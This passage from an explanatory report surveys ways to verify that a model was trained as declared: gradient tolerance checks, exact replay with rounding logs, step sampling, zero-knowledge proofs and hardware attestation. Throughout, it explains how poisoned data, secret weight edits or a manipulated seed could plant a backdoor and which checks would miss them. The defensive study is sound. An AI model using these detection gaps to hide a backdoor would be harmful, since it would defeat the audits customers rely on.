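Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, try to set the tolerance more carefully. They repeat honest training on ten GPUs, record how much the gradients differ, and set limits at several percentiles of those differences, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. A committee checks randomly chosen intervals after the trainer has committed to its results. None of the attacks tested got past the check. With the same limits on other data and hardware, the check wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest work on average and 1.1% at worst. The check added 14.3% to the computation.

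The method targets only deviations that push the gradients past the limit. It does not cover attacks on the training program's running averages, and it needs an honest majority on the committee. Its result of zero is for particular attacks, and somebody may devise others.

### Removing the disagreement

An auditor who can reproduce the training exactly needs no tolerance for numerical differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieves exact reproduction by having the trainer calculate with extra digits and round after each intermediate result. Rounding removes nearly all the discrepancies between machines, but occasionally two machines get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded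 near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices.

With the log, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct about 25 values or fewer per step. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 18 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights, as the original proof-of-learning protocol does.

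The approach is called optimistic verification because the customer accepts the model unless someone challenges it. An auditor who makes a challenge repeats the training and hashes each checkpoint. If the final hashes differ, the two parties compare the hashes halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the divergence, and so on. For Osier's 3,750 steps, 12 comparisons would isolate the disputed step. A judge then repeats only that step and decides which party is wrong, so a false accusation by an auditor would fail.

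Srivastava and colleagues imagine a customer who calls in an auditor after noticing suspicious behaviour. Marlpit would not notice a dormant backdoor, so it would have to order the audit routinely before deployment. The trainer must also show the auditor its data and weights. A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding log, although the researchers argue that this would give the trainer too little influence to plant a chosen backdoor. They leave a full analysis to later work.

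Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further and rebuilt the arithmetic so that every supported machine performs each sum in the same order. They used this arithmetic to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone with a consumer graphics card can repeat a step and should get exactly the published result. If the hashes match, that step contained no undeclared example, however small its effect.

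Training this way was about five times slower on the full cluster than with ordinary optimised software. The researchers could train Open-1B on only a tenth of the text used for a comparable open model, and it does worse than that model on benchmarks. No single auditor can repeat all 80,957 steps on one machine, so the researchers hope that many volunteers will each check a few.

### How many steps to check

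The formula for reading a random sample of documents, 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, also works for training steps. Here *k* is the number of steps with an undeclared change and *s* is the share of all steps that the auditor repeats. The table gives her chance of catching at least one changed step if she recognises every one she repeats.

| Steps with an undeclared change | 1% repeated | 5% repeated | 26% repeated |
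|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 95% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

Checking one step in a hundred would probably have exposed the 250 poisoned documents in the Souly experiment if each had fallen into a different step. The same check would probably miss the ten examples that Paxton-Fear used if they were spread over ten steps. A secret weight edit during the run needs only one step, so the check would be even more likely to miss it. An edit after the run is easier to catch, because the reviewer can always check whether the released file matches the hash of the last checkpoint.

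The table's figures also depend on the auditor recognizing every bad step she checks, which is realistic only if she can reproduce steps exactly. If half the bad steps fall within her tolerance and she misses them, the 92% falls to 71% and the 10% to 5%.

Liu and Sharma built a system that checks about 1% of training steps by repeating them during the run. After every update, it multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashes the result, which gives a quick fingerprint of the model. The fingerprints link each step to the next. On models of up to two billion weights, the system lengthened training by at most 19%. It almost always detected added data in the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. However, Liu and Sharma spread the additions evenly over the run, and sampling works best in that case.

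Their speed also depends on a generous assumption. The checking program runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that scrambling its code stops the trainer from altering or imitating it, even if the trainer is an attacker.

A fine-tune like Osier's is small enough for Marlpit to repeat in full, so it doesn't need to sample. If Osier hands over its sessions, code and settings, Marlpit could fine-tune the laboratory's base model itself and use the result. The weights wouldn't have to match Osier's, as long as the model worked equally well. This would eliminate undeclared sessions, later edits and swapped files without requiring any proof. It would leave any poison the reviewer missed in the sessions, and anything already in the base model. Osier may refuse, since its sessions are probably the most valuable thing it owns.

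### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could help with a supplier that won't share its data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a proof of training that lets a developer show it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset while revealing nothing else about either. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure doesn't stay secret, because the person checking the proof has to know which algorithm it concerns.

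The developer's software rewrites a training step as a large set of equations. It then commits to the weights, the data and every intermediate value, and proves that these satisfy the equations. Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol proves such a sum without the verifier having to add it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, which the developer's software uses to fold the sum into one half as long. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. A false claim passes only if the verifier happens to send numbers for which the checks still hold.

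Proofs of training take much longer to make than to check. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), the largest model listed with a proof of a training step has 13 billion weights. That proof covers a LoRA step and was produced by a system called VeriLoRA. Making it took about 1,000 times as long as running the step. Xia, Xu and Wang present *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) as the first such proof for deep learning, though it was for far smaller networks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the proofs of many adapter steps into one, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a result about the finished model instead of the steps.

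| System | What one proof covers | Largest model | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | A full training step on 16 images | 10 million weights | 22 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | An adapter step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | An adapter step | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds for 3B to 13B models |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The model's loss on text chosen by an auditor | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

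At three minutes a step, proving Osier's 3,750 steps would take one data-centre GPU about eight days. This estimate is rough because proving time depends on the length of the text, and programming sessions are long. Osier would also have to link the proofs to show that each step began where the previous one ended. Even so, proving the training of an adapter is starting to look practical.

Existing methods of proving that a model was trained as declared are impractical for pretraining. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that they would multiply the computation a run needs by about 500,000. At that rate, a month of training would take some 40,000 years to prove on the same machines.

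Existing proofs of training use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas GPUs round intermediate results. Such a proof therefore describes a computation similar but not identical to the actual training run. For the proof to apply to the released weights, a developer would have to train the model using the proof's arithmetic.

*zkLLMPoT* is faster relative to the size of the task because it leaves out gradients and weight updates. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the proof establishes the model's loss on that text. This prevents cheating on a benchmark, but a model with a dormant backdoor would still get a valid proof of its good score.

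Peigné and colleagues propose a scheme with less overhead for large pretraining runs. The developer would commit to the data, the initial weights and the model's design, then publish hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds. Devices on the cables between machines would record the traffic independently. An auditor would choose moments at random and demand proofs only for those, using the GPU's own arithmetic. They estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion weights, but nobody has built the system. They list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk, takes a more cautious approach. Its *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes re-execution on isolated machines the main plan and keeps zero-knowledge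 proofs as an alternative if they mature.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment can attest to training as well as to the model behind an API. For training, the processor signs a report covering the training program, the data it read and the weights it produced. The platform-signed AIBOM contains a similar claim, but the key that signs this report is held in the chip, so the machine's operator can't sign a false report without breaking into the hardware.

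Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the machine trains normally and signs the result, though running inside the protected area slows it somewhat. But Marlpit would have to trust the manufacturer and a kind of chip that has leaked information before. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Peigné and colleagues say that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

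These risks matter less to Marlpit than they would to two rival governments, because an attacker who can break into a protected processor probably has easier ways to reach a billing company. But attestation would work only if Osier had rented suitable machines and switched on the protection before training, because a processor cannot attest to a run that has already finished.

### What a perfect proof would establish

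Suppose Osier could overcome every practical problem and supply a flawless proof covering every step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing proofs of training show that the final model came from the training data and a random seed through the stated procedure. For Marlpit, such a proof would show that the declared sessions, code and seed, applied to the declared base model, produced exactly these weights. Osier could not have added a last-minute session, edited a few neurons or substituted another file. The reviewer would only have to check that the hash of the data in the proof matched the sessions she had audited.

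The seed needs separate attention because of the white-box attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, which tampers only with the random numbers. Even with a proof, somebody has to take the choice of seed out of Osier's hands:

1. Osier publishes one hash that covers the base model, the sessions, the code and the settings.
2. A public source that Osier doesn't control, such as a lottery draw on an agreed later date, supplies a random number.
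3. The seed is the hash of Osier's commitment and the public number together.

Osier can't predict the draw, and it can't change its data or code afterwards without breaking the commitment. It could still prepare many commitments and keep the run it liked best, so Marlpit should insist on one commitment, agreed in advance. The code must also specify how to turn the seed into random numbers, since this varies between machines. A seed fixed in this way would rule out manipulated randomness.

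The proof would show only that the declared training program ran as written. If the program contained a line that altered seven neurons at the end of training, the proof would confirm that the line had run. Someone still has to read the program, but it is ordinary software that a competent engineer can review.

Osier's proof also would not establish that the training data was clean. If ten of the 60,000 sessions were poisoned, faithful training on all of them would produce a backdoored model and a valid proof. The same applies to the laboratory's base model, which appears in the proof only as a hash. To extend the guarantee to the base model, the laboratory would have to prove its own pretraining, and someone would have to audit perhaps a billion documents for a few hundred bad ones.
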